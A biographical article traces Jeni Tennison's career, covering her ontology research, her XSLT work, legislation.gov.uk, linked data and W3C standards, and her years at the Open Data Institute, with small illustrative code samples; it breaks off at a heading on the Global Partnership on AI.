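# Jeni Tennison: her career from XML and legislation.gov.uk to the Open Data Institute and Connected by Data

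## What did Jeni Tennison study, and how did she become known for XML?

Jeni Tennison is a British technologist who works on how people structure, publish and govern data. She earned a psychology degree from the University of Nottingham in 1994 and a PhD there in 1999. She then became an independent consultant, working mostly on XML, a text format that labels the parts of a document or dataset with named tags. Later she was technical architect and lead developer of legislation.gov.uk, the British government's online statute book. In 2012 she joined the Open Data Institute, which promotes open data (data that anyone may access, use and share). The institute's online biography, *Jeni Tennison*, lists her as technical director and deputy chief executive, and records that she received an OBE, a British state honour, in the 2014 New Year Honours. She became the institute's chief executive in 2016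 and its vice president in 2020, and left at the end of 2021. In 2022 she founded Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI. She plans to close it in 2027.

### A psychologist in knowledge engineering

Tennison wrote her thesis, *Living ontologies* (1999), in Nottingham's School of Psychology, which also funded the research. Her supervisor was Nigel Shadbolt, later a co-founder of the Open Data Institute. Some later biographies call the doctorate a PhD in AI, which is fair in the 1990s sense of the term. Her subject was knowledge engineering, the branch of AI in which people elicit what experts know and encode it in a form a computer can reason with. A language model, by contrast, picks up its knowledge from large amounts of text.

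The field's early products were expert systems, small programs that did a specialist's task or helped with it. By Tennison's account, they were hard to maintain, the methods for building them did not scale, and they could not explain their answers well enough for the people using them. In 1982 the AI researcher Allen Newell attributed the maintenance problem to programmers mixing facts about the subject with the code that used them. Engineers then began to write general methods for solving a type of problem separately from the ontology, an explicit description of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them. An ontology of igneous rocks, for instance, might divide rocks by grain size and link each rock to the minerals it contains. Several programs could then share the same ontology.

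Someone still had to fill the ontology, and psychology was useful for this. Knowledge engineers asked experts to sort cards into piles and name the piles, or to say how two of three things were alike and the third different. The second technique came from the psychologist George Kelly's personal construct theory of 1955. The work was slow because the experts were busy, and some of them suspected that the finished system would replace them.

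### Living ontologies and APECKS

Experts also disagree. They may use different words for one concept, or one word for two concepts, and an engineer who wants a single ontology has to pick a side. Tennison described a classical extreme, in which the engineer supposes that one true ontology lies beneath the various opinions and tries to find it, and a constructivist view, in which several ontologies can be equally valid, each with its merits for a particular purpose. She took the constructivist side and argued that engineers should not force consensus on a subject. A "living ontology" would grow and change as different people contribute to it.

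To try this out she built APECKS, the Adaptive Presentation Environment for Collaborative Knowledge Structuring, which people used through a web browser. Tennison and Shadbolt presented the system at a workshop in *APECKS* (1998), before the thesis was complete. APECKS gave each person their own ontology, whereas most comparable systems held one agreed version and restricted who could change it.

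In her mammals example, an imaginary professor enters a sample of species, such as the gorilla, the polar bear and the three-toed sloth. He then builds several classifications of the sample, each following a published taxonomy from a different period. A beginner doing the same job would get prompts, including a suggestion to divide a class that had grown large. APECKS also checked for contradictions. In another of her examples, a geology student gives andesite a low quartz score, then files it under light rocks and says that light rocks are high in quartz. The software points out the contradiction and leaves the student to decide which statement is wrong.

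Tennison took her scheme for comparing ontologies from Mildred Shaw and Brian Gaines, who in 1989 had sorted the differences between experts by whether their terms matched and whether their concepts matched. APECKS applied a version of this test to the classes in two ontologies, comparing each class's name and the species in it. The results below come from comparing George Gaylord Simpson's 1945 taxonomy with Corbet and Hill's from 1991.

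| Relation | Name | Members | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Same | Same | Both taxonomies put the grey squirrel and the brown rat in Rodentia |
| Correspondence | Different | Same | The three-toed sloth is in Edentata for Simpson, in Xenarthra for Corbet and Hill |
| Conflict | Same | Different | Insectivora contains the hedgehog in both, but Simpson adds the rufous elephant shrew |
| Contrast | Different | Different | Corbet and Hill's Scandentia has no counterpart in Simpson |

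Beside each difference, APECKS listed ways the user could respond: rename the class, change its members, or attach a note explaining the choice. Other users could read the notes and reply. This was meant to get people to discuss why they differed. Some differences were only in naming, such as Edentata and Xenarthra, which in this sample are two names for the same group. Others were factual, such as the one over the elephant shrew, which later analysis showed is not closely related to the hedgehog it resembles.

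The test was crude. It matched names letter by letter, so it treated a misspelling of Tubulidentata, the aardvark's order, as two experts using different terms. Its results also depended on which species people had entered. One example, such as a sloth, is weak evidence that two classes coincide, and Tennison acknowledged that APECKS could build inaccurate hierarchies when it had few examples.

### Twelve students and twenty mammals

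To evaluate APECKS, Tennison recruited twelve undergraduates from Nottingham's School of Life Science, who received £10 each. The students stood in for experts because trained knowledge engineers were too rare and busy to recruit in any number, and because APECKS still lacked many features that specialists would need. She started the students off with twenty species and five ready-made classifications, then randomly assigned each student to one of three groups. One group was to help build a mammal-spotter's guide, another a feeding guide for zoos, and the third a guide to the mammals that holidaymakers might meet.

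Each student spent about two and a half hours on the system, in four sessions over two and a half weeks. The software logged the pages they visited, and after every session they rated six activities on a seven-point scale from "extremely difficult" to "extremely easy". A knowledge engineer later scored the finished ontologies on seven-point scales for qualities such as detail, consistency and usefulness.

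The students found APECKS easier with practice. They rated finding information, adding it and comparing ontologies significantly easier in the last session than in the first. For finding information, the change across sessions was significant (F(3,33) = 8.93, p < 0.001). Removing information and holding discussions did not get significantly easier. The number of classes in the students' ontologies rose with each session.

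The students also took more interest in each other's work. Visits to other people's material made up 3% of page requests in the first session, 11% in the second and 29% in the fourth. From the second session onwards, the experimenter instructed students to look at the comparisons and comment on other people's work, which explains part of the increase. The rise from 11% to 29% is better evidence of growing interest because the instructions did not change between those sessions, though there may simply have been more to look at by then.

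The whole design led up to discussion, but that step went worst. Students said they had nothing to reply to, disliked waiting for answers, and were shy about criticising. One said that others had often used "a totally different method of categorising which was totally justified", which is almost the constructivist position and left the student with little to argue about.

The students' ontologies averaged 23.4 for quality on a combined scale from 7 to 49, against 42.8 for the ready-made ones. This gap is not very informative, since most of the ready-made set followed scientific taxonomies and the students were beginners with only an afternoon to work. If constructivists are right, people who want ontologies for different purposes should build different ones. The mammal-spotting group did cover the animals' physical form more fully than the zoo-feeding group, with average scores of 5.3 and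 2.4 out of 7 (t(7) = 3.25, p < 0.05). But this is weak evidence at most, because the test involved only nine people, the groups did not differ significantly when Tennison tested form, diet and habitat together, and overall quality was much the same in all three groups.

The small study showed that twelve beginners could produce usable classifications without a knowledge engineer to interview them, and several said that the comparisons gave them ideas. It could not show whether the comparisons made the ontologies better, because no group worked without them, or how APECKS ranked against rival systems, because Tennison tested none. She stated both limits and proposed experiments to address them as future work. She also warned that she had run many statistical tests on the page logs without adjusting for their number, so some of the significant results there are probably chance.

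Three years later, Tennison, O'Hara and Shadbolt (2002) published *APECKS*, a 48-page account of the tool and its evaluation, in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. Kieron O'Hara had supplied the knowledge engineering experience for the student trial.

### From ontologies to XML

By then Tennison had moved into XML, which the last chapter of her thesis connects to her earlier research. XML was still new, having been approved in 1998 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards. Anyone can invent XML tags, but people who want to exchange documents need to agree on them. They record the agreement in a schema, a formal list of the tags allowed and what each may contain. Tennison saw that a schema was very like an ontology. She expected that people with no special training would soon be writing schemas and would need help to do it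 together. An earlier version of APECKS had included a small template language she designed to turn stored facts about a rock into a readable web page. She compared it to the stylesheet language that the W3C was then drafting for XML.

Part of that W3C project became XSLT, a language for turning one XML document into another, or into a web page. Television listings, the running example in one of her books, show what it does. A broadcaster might store a programme like this:

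```xml
<programme>
  <title>Garden Birds</title>
  <start>20:00</start>
  <channel>Two</channel>
</programme>
```

The tags identify the title and the time but contain no instructions about how they should look. An XSLT stylesheet supplies those in the form of templates:

```xml
<xsl:template match="programme">
  <li><b><xsl:value-of select="title"/></b>,
    <xsl:value-of select="start"/></li>
</xsl:template>
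```

An XSLT processor, the software that runs the stylesheet, applies this template to each programme in the listings and writes an item in a web page's list, with the title in bold followed by the starting time, such as "**Garden Birds**, 20:00". It leaves out the channel because the template doesn't include it. A second stylesheet could make a page for each channel from the same file, without anyone retyping the listings. The expressions "title" and "start" belong to XPath, a companion language for picking out parts of an XML document.

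Tennison built her reputation largely by explaining XSLT. She published a journal article, *The many faces of XSLT* (2000), and regularly posted on XSL-List, a public mailing list where programmers asked for help with XSLT. Her tutorial site, *Jeni's XSLT Pages*, began mainly as links to her answers there, and she thanked the people who "post interesting problems".

Tennison then wrote three books on XSLT. *XSLT and XPath On The Edge* (2001) was for people who already knew the language and wanted advice on what she called "the difficult stuff". *Beginning XSLT* (2002) was a step-by-step introduction for newcomers to both XML and XSLT. Its publisher, Wrox, went out of business, and Apress republished the book in 2004. *Beginning XSLT 2.0* (2005) covered the next version of the language in more than 800 pages, for readers who might never have programmed, and included the example of putting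 television listings online. All three books explain how to do particular tasks. For a reference work, she sent readers to a rival author, Michael Kay, who was also the technical reviewer of the 2005 book.

### EXSLT, the W3C and an award

The first version of XSLT left gaps, which the makers of processors filled with their own extra functions. Tennison objected in an early proposal, *User-Defined Extension Functions in XSLT*, that a stylesheet author who relied on these functions could do only what one vendor had thought of. She co-founded EXSLT, a volunteer effort to agree on a common set, and submitted its module of basic functions in March 2001 (Tennison 2001, *EXSLT*).

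One function in that module, node-set, let a stylesheet process its own temporary results. Suppose the television page should list the evening's programmes in order of time, with a heading wherever the hour changes. The natural way is to sort the programmes into a temporary list, then compare each with the one before. In XSLT 1.0, a stylesheet could create that list and copy it into the page, but could not search it or apply templates to it. The node-set function converted the list into a form that allowed both. One programmer, asking for the function on Mozilla's bug tracker, wrote that it was the only extension he needed.

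Several processors already had such a function, but under different names, so a stylesheet that ran in one could fail in another. In the terms of her thesis, this was correspondence, meaning two terms for one concept. With APECKS she had wanted to keep such differences and discuss them, but they were a nuisance for software that had to run everywhere, so EXSLT settled on one name. She also wanted decisions made quickly. In a message to XSL-List, Tennison (2001) suggested a review period of "a week or two" for each proposed function, so that anyone who asked for changes months later could be told "you had your chance".

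The agreement did not oblige anyone to implement the functions. Six years later David Carlisle, in *The EXSLT node-set function* (2007), found that the Opera browser supported the shared function and that Firefox had it only in test versions. Internet Explorer still offered an identical function under Microsoft's name. XSLT 2.0 lifted the restriction that had made node-set necessary. Other parts of EXSLT lasted. Saxonica, which makes the Saxon processor, lists EXSLT's mathematical and date functions among those Saxon supports.

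Tennison was also one of many contributors to XSLT 2.0. She served as an invited expert (the W3C's term for a participant who does not represent a member organisation) on the W3C's XSL Working Group while it developed the standard. Her own projects were more specialised. According to O'Reilly's *Jeni Tennison*, a publisher's biography, she was the main developer of DTLL, a language for defining types of data, and one of the developers of LMNL and Creole. Those two dealt with overlapping structures, such as a sentence that runs across two lines of verse. XML handles these badly because it requires every tagged part to sit wholly inside another.

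In July 2002 ActiveState, a Canadian software company, gave Tennison one of its two annual awards for XSLT. Prescod (2002), in *Active Award winners for XSLT*, explained that ActiveState's own developers chose the winner of her prize, the Activators' Choice. The biography in *Beginning XSLT* says that she "was voted" XSLT programmer of the year, which could wrongly suggest a poll of users. The open-source community chose the winner of the other award, picking Matt Sergeant, who invented the web server tool AxKit, from a shortlist that included Tennison. Prescod introduced her as a regular contributor to XSL-List and the leader of EXSLT.

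Tennison's consulting work covered fields including journal publishing, medieval manuscripts, financial services and legislation, according to *Dr. Jeni Tennison*, an XML Summer School biography from that period.

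## What did she build for legislation.gov.uk and data.gov.uk?

By 2010 Tennison spent most of her time on legislation. She worked for The Stationery Office (TSO), a private company that published UK legislation under contract to The National Archives, the government's official archive. On 29 July 2010 The National Archives launched legislation.gov.uk, where anyone can read the law for free.

### One site for the statute book

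New Acts often amend old ones, so a reader may need a law as Parliament passed it, as it stands today, or as it stood on a date in between. Before 2010 the government kept the original texts on one website and the amended texts on another, the Statute Law Database. According to Binary Law's *The Statute Law Database*, officials in 1999 were still considering whether to make the amended texts free or charge a subscription.

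Readers could also misunderstand the laws they found. John Sheridan, head of legislation services at The National Archives, observed in *Putting APIs first* (2012), an article for the Government Digital Service, that many people assume any law they see online is current, in force and applicable where they live. The new site put both collections in one place and added a timeline of each law's versions.

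In its press release *World leader website launched* (Wired-Gov, 2010), The National Archives promised details of everything on the statute book. Tennison described the coverage more exactly in *Introduction* (2011), a message to a mailing list. She wrote that legislation.gov.uk had the original text of laws since 1988, amended texts going back no further than 1991 (2006 for Northern Ireland), and scans of some older Acts. Its main focus, she said, was on current users, not historians.

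Sheridan supplied the vision and led the work for The National Archives. Tennison was TSO's lead developer, and Sheridan also called her the site's technical architect. In a comment under his article, he wrote that the API was "in no small measure Jeni's work", and credited her colleagues too. Her thank-you post, *legislation.gov.uk credit where it's due* (2010), names nineteen people. Carey Farrell ran the project at TSO, Paul Appleby shaped the early architecture and the XML format, the design firm Bunnyfoot worked on the site's look, and Clare Allison of The National Archives oversaw the content's accuracy.

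### The API came first

The team first built an API, which lets one program request data or services from another, and then built the public website on it. The API had been running for about a year when the website launched. Building the website helped improve the API, because legal experts who had struggled to check raw XML could spot errors on a formatted page, and the developers found things the API lacked, such as a reliable link to each law's table of contents.

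The site stored its texts in a native XML database, which keeps each document's structure intact. This suits legislation better than a database of rows and columns, because an Act nests paragraphs inside sections and schedules, and lawyers cite it at every level. Tennison gave the example of a real citation that went down to "Sch. 3 para. 13(1)(b)(2)". The site held nearly 60,000 laws, the most complex of them in about a hundred versions. Tennison counted 6.5 million documents, including every version of every part.

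Each document came in several formats, and the server chose between them by content negotiation, in which a program's request lists the formats it can accept and the server picks one. A browser can therefore get a web page from the same address where another program gets XML. Users can also get the XML by adding "/data.xml" to a page's address.

### One Act at three kinds of address

The addresses are URIs, web-style addresses that identify a thing or a document about it. The launch announcement, *legislation.gov.uk API* (2010), describes three kinds. Here they are for the Charities Act 1993, leaving out the site's name at the front:

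| Kind of URI | Address | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `/id/ukpga/1993/10` | The Act in the abstract, whatever its wording at any time |
| Document | `/ukpga/1993/10` | The current text |
| Representation | `/ukpga/1993/10/data.xml` | The current text in XML |

The letters stand for "UK Public General Act", and 10 is the Act's number within its year. The identifier refers to the Act as an abstract work, which a server can't send, so when a program requests the identifier, the server redirects it to the document. The program then requests the document, and the server returns the text in a suitable format, along with the address of that representation. *Legislation API* (Tabone, 2017) explains the scheme with a model from library cataloguing, which distinguishes *Hamlet* the play from its first draft, and the draft from a printed edition.

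When the site launched, the Academies Act 2010 was due to add some lines to the Charities Act on 1 January 2011. Sheridan used this example in a talk reported in *1267 and all that* (2010), in which he said that the statute book has "known pasts, known futures, and unknown futures". Adding "/enacted" to the document URI gives the text that Parliament passed in 1993. Adding "/2010-12-31" gives the text without the new lines, and "/2011-01-01" gives it with them. Adding "/prospective" shows amendments that Parliament has passed but that are not yet in force. The identifier stays the same, so a link to the Act in general still works after every amendment.

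Similar endings pick out a single section, or the law as it applies in Scotland only.

### Who used it, and did it set a standard?

This precision let other people build on the statute book without copying it. By the launch, ESD Toolkit had linked its list of local councils' legal powers and duties to the new URIs. In a 2012 GDS article, Sheridan cited two iPhone and iPad apps and a service that law lecturers used to publish extracts for their courses.

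Reuse also helped with the site's worst problem, which was that its editors were falling behind on amendments. They could apply amendments only to Acts, not to the regulations made under them, and the number of amendments grew every year. So Sheridan invited outsiders to help update the database, and his staff reviewed their work. The Practical Law Company, which sold legal information, paid people to do this and brought the Companies Act 2006 fully up to date. The company could then use the updated Act in its own products, and so could everyone else.

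The API is still in service. The data.gov.uk entry for The National Archives' *Legislation API* was updated on 24 June 2026. A catalogue entry is weak evidence that people use the API, but in April 2026 the company MCPBundles was also offering *UK Legislation*, a connector to the API that searches the law and retrieves its full text.

Some of Tennison's biographies credit the design with setting a new standard for publishing law online. People outside the project admired it. The legal newsletter infolaw called the launch "a significant landmark achievement". In Canada, Slaw's *New U.K. Legislation Site* (2010) welcomed its "permanent, rational URIs" but noted that the search seemed to cover only titles. Karen Suhaka, who had converted bills from the US states to XML, commented under Sheridan's article that she regretted not building in an API from the beginning. Another commenter asked which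 of its principles other countries should adopt.

These reactions show that specialists saw the site as a model, but none reports another country adopting its design. "Standard" is therefore fair praise for the site's quality but unproven as a claim about its influence. The site's XML format did not become the international norm. In *Technology choices factsheet*, officials preferred a rival, Akoma Ntoso, which they called the emerging international standard and found easier to work with. The site's URIs could accommodate the change well, since the API could offer the new format at the old addresses with "/data.akn" on the end.

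### Linked data for data.gov.uk

Tennison also worked on data.gov.uk, the government's catalogue of open data, which opened to the public in January 2010. Sheridan led its work on linked data, and the government was advised by Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and Shadbolt, Tennison's former supervisor. In *The Real Deal*, Tennison (2009) wrote that she had "somehow been sucked into" the effort. She worked out methods for publishing the data and explained them on her blog.

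Linked data is data published on the web that uses URIs to identify the things it describes, so that datasets can refer to one another. A school might publish its open days, while the schools inspectorate publishes a report on the school and a government department publishes the school's pupil numbers. If they all use the same URI for the school, a program can combine the facts without guessing whether two similar names refer to the same place. Publishers write the facts in RDF, a standard model in which every fact consists of a thing, a property and a value, such as a school, its number of pupils, and 420.

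The properties also have URIs, and publishers may invent their own properties. In *Why linked data for data.gov.uk*, Tennison (2010) thought it futile to expect everyone to describe a school in one agreed way. If two publishers later find that they use different properties for the same fact, someone can add a statement that the properties are equivalent. This approach was close to the one in her thesis, in which experts kept their own ontologies and compared them afterwards.

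In *Expressing statistics with RDF* (2009), Tennison described a pattern for statistics that she and other developers had discussed on a government mailing list. Every figure got its own URI, so that people could attach information to, say, Cornwall's 2001 population of 499,399. But every figure had to repeat its year, even when the whole dataset came from one year, and she left that problem open. Rusbridge (2009), in *Linked Statistics & other data*, thought the result "pretty horribly verbose", though it was the first attempt he had seen to deal with real data that might matter to science.

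A better method grew out of a workshop that the Office for National Statistics hosted in February 2010. In *Semantic Statistics*, Cyganiak, Tennison and colleagues (2010) showed how to combine linked data with SDMX, the standard that bodies such as Eurostat and the World Bank use to exchange statistics. The core of this work became the RDF Data Cube Vocabulary, which identifies each figure by its dimensions. In the W3C's example of life expectancy in Wales, the dimensions are place, period and sex. The figure for men in Newport in 2004–2006, for instance, is 76.7 years. A publisher can group figures that share some dimensions into a "slice". The example groups 24 figures into six slices of four, and each slice gives its period and sex only once. This removes much of the repetition that had troubled Tennison.

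The first W3C draft of *The RDF Data Cube Vocabulary* (2012) lists her as author and Richard Cyganiak and Dave Reynolds as editors. The vocabulary became a W3C standard in January 2014, and Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, describes it as the primary standard for statistical linked data in Europe and beyond.

### Was linked data worth the trouble?

Some developers thought that linked data meant one giant government database, or that academics and big companies had talked ministers into it. Tennison rejected those ideas but accepted the complaint that linked data was hard work. The tools did not yet make it easy enough for departments to publish RDF or for developers to use it. Most projects combined only a few datasets, and simpler formats were good enough for them.

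She answered that most of the labour lies in cleaning and structuring data, which any reusable format requires. Once the data is in RDF, software can easily produce the simpler formats from it, and the RDF remains available for harder jobs. Publishers could also start small, as they had on the early web, and each shared URI would make the next dataset more useful. Hugh Glaser of the company Seme4 similarly argued to universities, in a panel discussion reported by UKOLN, that conventional data integration was expensive because organisations paid for every modification, whereas linked data let them proceed gradually at low risk and cost.

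The argument about gradual growth was a forecast, and Tennison admitted as much: "Is this a kind of faith? Maybe. I believe in the web." The forecast was too hopeful. Digital by Default's *Three posts that influenced my ideas on the 'web of data'* (2015), though sympathetic, looked back on a similar vision from ten years earlier and concluded that the web had mostly gone a different way.

### What does a URI name?

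In March 2011 Berners-Lee appointed Tennison to the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, a small committee that seeks consensus on the web's general design principles. Its co-chair announced the appointment and cited her work on XML and open public-sector data (Mendelsohn, 2011). She served two terms, ending in 2015.

The group had spent years on a dispute about what a URI names, which *What Do URIs Mean Anyway?* (Tennison, 2011) illustrated with *Moby Dick*. Suppose a URI leads to the Wikipedia page about the novel, and a dataset gives an author for whatever the URI names. The author should be Herman Melville if the URI names the novel, but Wikipedia's editors if it names the page. A program can't tell which is meant, though a person usually can.

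Under the group's existing rule, a URI that returned a document directly was the name of that document. A publisher who wanted a URI for a novel or a person had to redirect requests to a separate description, or use a URI containing a hash sign. The identifiers on legislation.gov.uk use redirection. Redirection requires an extra request, and some publishers lack the server access to set it up. In *Coca-Cola, Toucans and Charles Sanders Peirce*, Bergman argued that such extra steps had held back linked data. Cyganiak pointed out that the web might already have a billion pages that were each about one specific thing, and that their ordinary addresses could serve as names for those things.

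Tennison (2012), in *Content and descriptions of web resources*, also preferred to let a URI return a description of the thing it names, but expected firm opposition within the group. The following year she proposed a way round the question in *URLs in Data Primer* (2013), a W3C draft. In her example, a photo-sharing site publishes data about a picture and gives the address of the web page that displays it. The data includes the creator, Paul Downey, and an open licence, which both belong to the picture, and a last-modified date, which belongs to the page. A program that applied the licence to the page might republish text that the site had never agreed to share. Tennison suggested that the documentation state whether each property describes the page or the thing shown on it, so that developers could use the data correctly without deciding what the URI "really" names.

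Thompson, Rees and Tennison (2013) made the same proposal in a four-page conference paper, *URIs in data*. They expected no consensus and took no side. Thompson (2013) told the group that he had tried to introduce Tennison's approach without using any of the disputed words, such as "identify" and "resource". The paper had little visible effect on other researchers. By March 2025, its publisher's page showed 64 downloads and no citations.

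## What did she do at the Open Data Institute?

Tim Berners-Lee and Nigel Shadbolt founded the Open Data Institute in London in 2012. The Chancellor had announced it in the Autumn Statement of 2011, and a public agency, the Technology Strategy Board, pledged £10 million over five years. Ministers mainly wanted economic growth. According to the government's press release, *Open Data Institute appoints CEO* (2012), the institute would "demonstrate the commercial value of open data", support new businesses that used it, and help public bodies release more.

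### Her posts and their dates

On 12 September 2012 the institute named Tennison as technical director and Gavin Starks, founder of the environmental data firm AMEE, as chief executive. Tennison later also became deputy chief executive. She received an OBE in 2014 for services to technology and open data. She succeeded Starks as chief executive in 2016, became vice president and chief strategy adviser in 2020, and left at the end of 2021.

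Tennison moved from chief executive to vice president of the Open Data Institute in 2020, according to Creative Commons's copy of her institute biography. The institute's annual report for 2019 called her its chief executive, and in *January 2021 month notes* Tennison (2021) wrote of her time in that role in the past tense. Some accounts wrongly have her as chief executive until 2021. The mistake is easy to make because the institute now describes her in one sentence as its former chief executive and as having worked there for nine years.

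Louise Burke, who had joined in 2012 and had run the institute's finances and operations, succeeded Tennison. In October 2021 the Open Data Institute's *ODI team* page listed Burke as managing director and Tennison as vice president, both on the board. Burke is now chief executive.

### Certificates and spreadsheets

One of Tennison's early projects was the Open Data Certificate, which publishers received based on their own assessment of how well they had published a dataset. Tennison (2021) recalled in *April 2021 month notes* that many people thought, or hoped, that the institute had inspected the data and vouched for its quality. When the institute returned to the subject in 2021, she expected that customers would want assurance based on such an inspection, and that whoever provided it would have to stake its reputation on the result. She also co-created Datopolis, a board game about open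 data.

Her other technical work dealt with the files themselves. Much open data comes as CSV, the plainest form of a spreadsheet, in which each line is a row and commas separate the values. Almost any program can open a CSV file, but the file contains no explanation of its contents. Suppose a council publishes this list of schools:

```
school,opened,pupils
00123,03/09/2012,420
00124,05/01/2015,385
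```

A spreadsheet program may take the school codes for numbers and drop the zeros at the front. A British reader will take the first date for 3 September, and an American reader for 9 March. In 2014 Tennison began to co-chair the W3C's CSV on the Web Working Group, which tackled such problems without replacing CSV. The group's solution was a second file that describes the first. It uses JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. For the council's list, leaving out one line that identifies the standard, it could look like this:

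```json
{
  "url": "schools.csv",
  "tableSchema": {
    "columns": [
      {"titles": "school", "datatype": "string"},
      {"titles": "opened",
       "datatype": {"base": "date", "format": "dd/MM/yyyy"}},
      {"titles": "pupils", "datatype": "integer"}
    ],
    "primaryKey": "school"
  }
}
```

A program that reads both files will keep the codes as text ("string") and read the first date as 3 September. It can also report an error if someone enters "about 400" for the number of pupils. The last line makes the school code the key to the table, so the program will report an error if two rows have the same code. The council can leave its original file unchanged and save the description beside it as `schools.csv-metadata.json`, the name that programs look for.

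A fuller description can give every school a URI, and software can then convert the rows to RDF. This partly answers the complaint that linked data was too much work, since the council starts from a file it already knows how to make, though someone still has to write the description. The W3C approved the group's specifications as standards in December 2015, and Tennison edited two of them with the developer Gregg Kellogg. The institute's developers built CSVlint, a tool that checks CSV files for errors.

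### How people look for data

In *The Trials and Tribulations of Working with Structured Data*, Koesten, Kacprzak, Tennison and colleagues (2017) studied people who have to find a dataset and decide whether they can use it. They interviewed 20 people from various professions and analysed search logs from a large data portal. From these they developed a framework with five parts: the person's task, the search, the evaluation of the results, a first exploration of the data, and its use.

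When evaluating a dataset, people asked whether it was relevant, usable in practice, and of good quality. To judge this, they needed information that isn't in the table itself, such as who had collected the data and how. The paper therefore recommends changes for publishers and developers of data catalogues to make. Twenty interviews are enough to identify such problems but not to measure how common they are, and a search log can't show whether the person found what they needed. Tennison was the third of the four authors, and Laura Koesten was the first.

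### From open data to trustworthy data

In 2014 Tennison published a *Guardian* article headlined "Open data is a public good. It should not be confused with data sharing". Unlike open data, shared data is available only to particular people or groups, under certain conditions. The institute came to show both on its Data Spectrum, which runs from closed through shared to open data.

The Open Data Institute was already working on shared data before Tennison became chief executive. For example, it helped to design the Open Banking Standard, which lets customers give a budgeting app permission to read their bank transactions through an API without making them open data. Under Tennison, this change of direction became the institute's stated purpose. By October 2020 the institute described its aim as "an open, trustworthy data ecosystem" in which people could make better decisions with data and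 manage any harm it caused.

The main argument for the change is that some very useful data is unsafe to publish. Health records are the familiar case, but the problem also affects data that isn't personal. In *May 2021 month notes*, Tennison (2021) described a conversation with the housing ministry about buildings with cladding like that of Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. A list of those buildings would help with the repairs, but it has to stay restricted because of threats of arson, even if it names no residents. An open licence solves neither this problem nor a second one she noted, that central authorities wanted data from other organisations but offered them only problems in return.

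The other argument concerns the public. In a YouGov survey for the Open Data Institute, most people thought it important that organisations use personal data ethically, but did not trust most organisations to do so. The institute also ran focus groups with the RSA, a London society for social reform, and concluded that people knew and cared more about the subject than is usually assumed. The institute offered organisations a Data Ethics Canvas, a set of prompts for spotting ethical problems in a project. At least 80 organisations in 57 countries had used it by the end of 2019, though this measures interest rather than better behaviour.

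### The data trust pilots

If data can't be open, someone has to decide who may use it. The institute's best-known proposal for this was the data trust, which it defined as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data. For instance, supermarkets and their suppliers might be unwilling to show each other how much food they throw away, but willing to give the figures to an independent body that lets researchers use them under agreed rules.

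With money from the government's Office for AI, the institute ran three pilots and published the results in 2019:

| Pilot | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Wildlife | Make data from around the world easier to use against the illegal wildlife trade |
| Food waste | Track and measure waste in supply chains |
| City services | Find out whether better use of data could support new services for residents |

*Data trusts: lessons from three pilots* found plenty of demand for ways to share data without losing people's trust, and treated data trusts as one of several ways to do this. The institute presented the findings to 200 people in London in April 2019, where, by its own account, the definition of a data trust "sparked lively debate".

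Part of the trouble was the word "trust". In English law, a trustee holds property on behalf of other people and owes them strict duties, but the institute's definition did not require a trust of that kind. In *Bottom-up data Trusts*, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence (2019) proposed that people use such legal trusts to pool their rights over their own data, and appoint trustees who would be bound to act in their interest. These trusts would be started by the people described by the data, whereas the institute's pilots started from a problem that organisations wanted to solve.

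In its annual report for that year, the Open Data Institute described the lessons, the event and the debate, but no trust that had started operating. The law firm Pinsent Masons, which had worked on the pilots, stayed on to explore what should come next. The institute moved to a broader term, "data institution", for an organisation that looks after data on behalf of others, usually for a public or shared purpose. A data trust is one form this could take. Shadbolt (2020), as chairman, reported a new programme on data institutions and an online event about them that more than 1,000 people joined. According to headlines on the Open Data Institute's *News* page, the programme won a grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the institute and Microsoft chose six groups for a network in which they could learn from each other.

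The programme went well enough that the institute reorganised its other work in the same way. At the end of 2020 it settled on five programmes: data institutions, data literacy, data assurance, evidence and foresight, and "data for challenges". Tennison wondered why she had not done this sooner, since people had been recommending it for years.

In notes from 2021, she wrote that a data institution can see which datasets people ask for, what they do with them and how well it works, so its designers should plan for it to report this to policymakers and funders. She was also advising at the time on a World Bank project about data trusts and data unions in poorer countries. She favoured experiments, but wrote that these bodies "can and will go wrong", so people need protection and a way to get redress, which is hard to provide where the state has little capacity.

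Funding is another obstacle. Tennison sat on the oversight group of OpenSAFELY, a system that lets researchers analyse English patient records without taking copies away. These records are a good example of valuable data that can't be open, and the group discussed how hard it was to fund infrastructure like OpenSAFELY.

### Did openness lose ground?

An institute that promotes both openness and trustworthiness may end up pushing less hard for openness, because companies will pay for advice on sharing data safely but few will pay for a campaign urging them to give it away. When she was vice president, Tennison told DataIQ's *The most influential people in data and AI* that the institute "mostly focuses on helping other organisations to embed better data practices".

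The institute's first £10 million grant ran out soon after Tennison became chief executive. For the next four years, about a third of its income came from a research and development grant from Innovate UK, formerly the Technology Strategy Board. The rest had to come from other funders and customers. Omidyar Network gave $2.5 million for the new mission, and the commercial partners in 2019 included Deutsche Bank, the engineering firm Arup and the financial data company Refinitiv. In *Jeni Tennison launches the ODI strategy*, Tennison wrote that the institute's progress over the next five years would depend on "the work we win" as well as on partnerships and support.

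The institute still worked on open data. In its manifesto, it called open data the foundation of the data infrastructure that societies rely on. In 2019 it paid for four local projects that used open geographical data. It also ran OpenActive, a scheme with Sport England that helps people find exercise sessions. By 2020, OpenActive was publishing more than 200,000 sessions a month.

In a report to Luminate, a foundation that had funded the institute from 2018 to 2020, Tennison described a growing tension between openness and trustworthiness. Around the same time, she reread the government's 2012 Open Data White Paper alongside its new National Data Strategy. She thought the White Paper had put too much weight on the public sector as a supplier of data and too little on sharing by companies, and that the new strategy had nearly the opposite fault. She could not tell which department was now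 responsible for making public data as open as possible. She added that open data had lacked strong outside campaigners for a few years.

This last remark is the best evidence that something was lost. The institute had been the obvious body to take that role, but it had become an adviser to governments and companies, a position that makes loud criticism awkward. It is hard to say how much difference a more combative institute would have made, because ministers' interests were changing anyway. The institute has kept its new emphasis since Tennison left. Its *About the ODI* page still uses the phrase "open, trustworthy data ecosystem", and now adds that AI systems will depend on it.

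### The Global Partnership on AI

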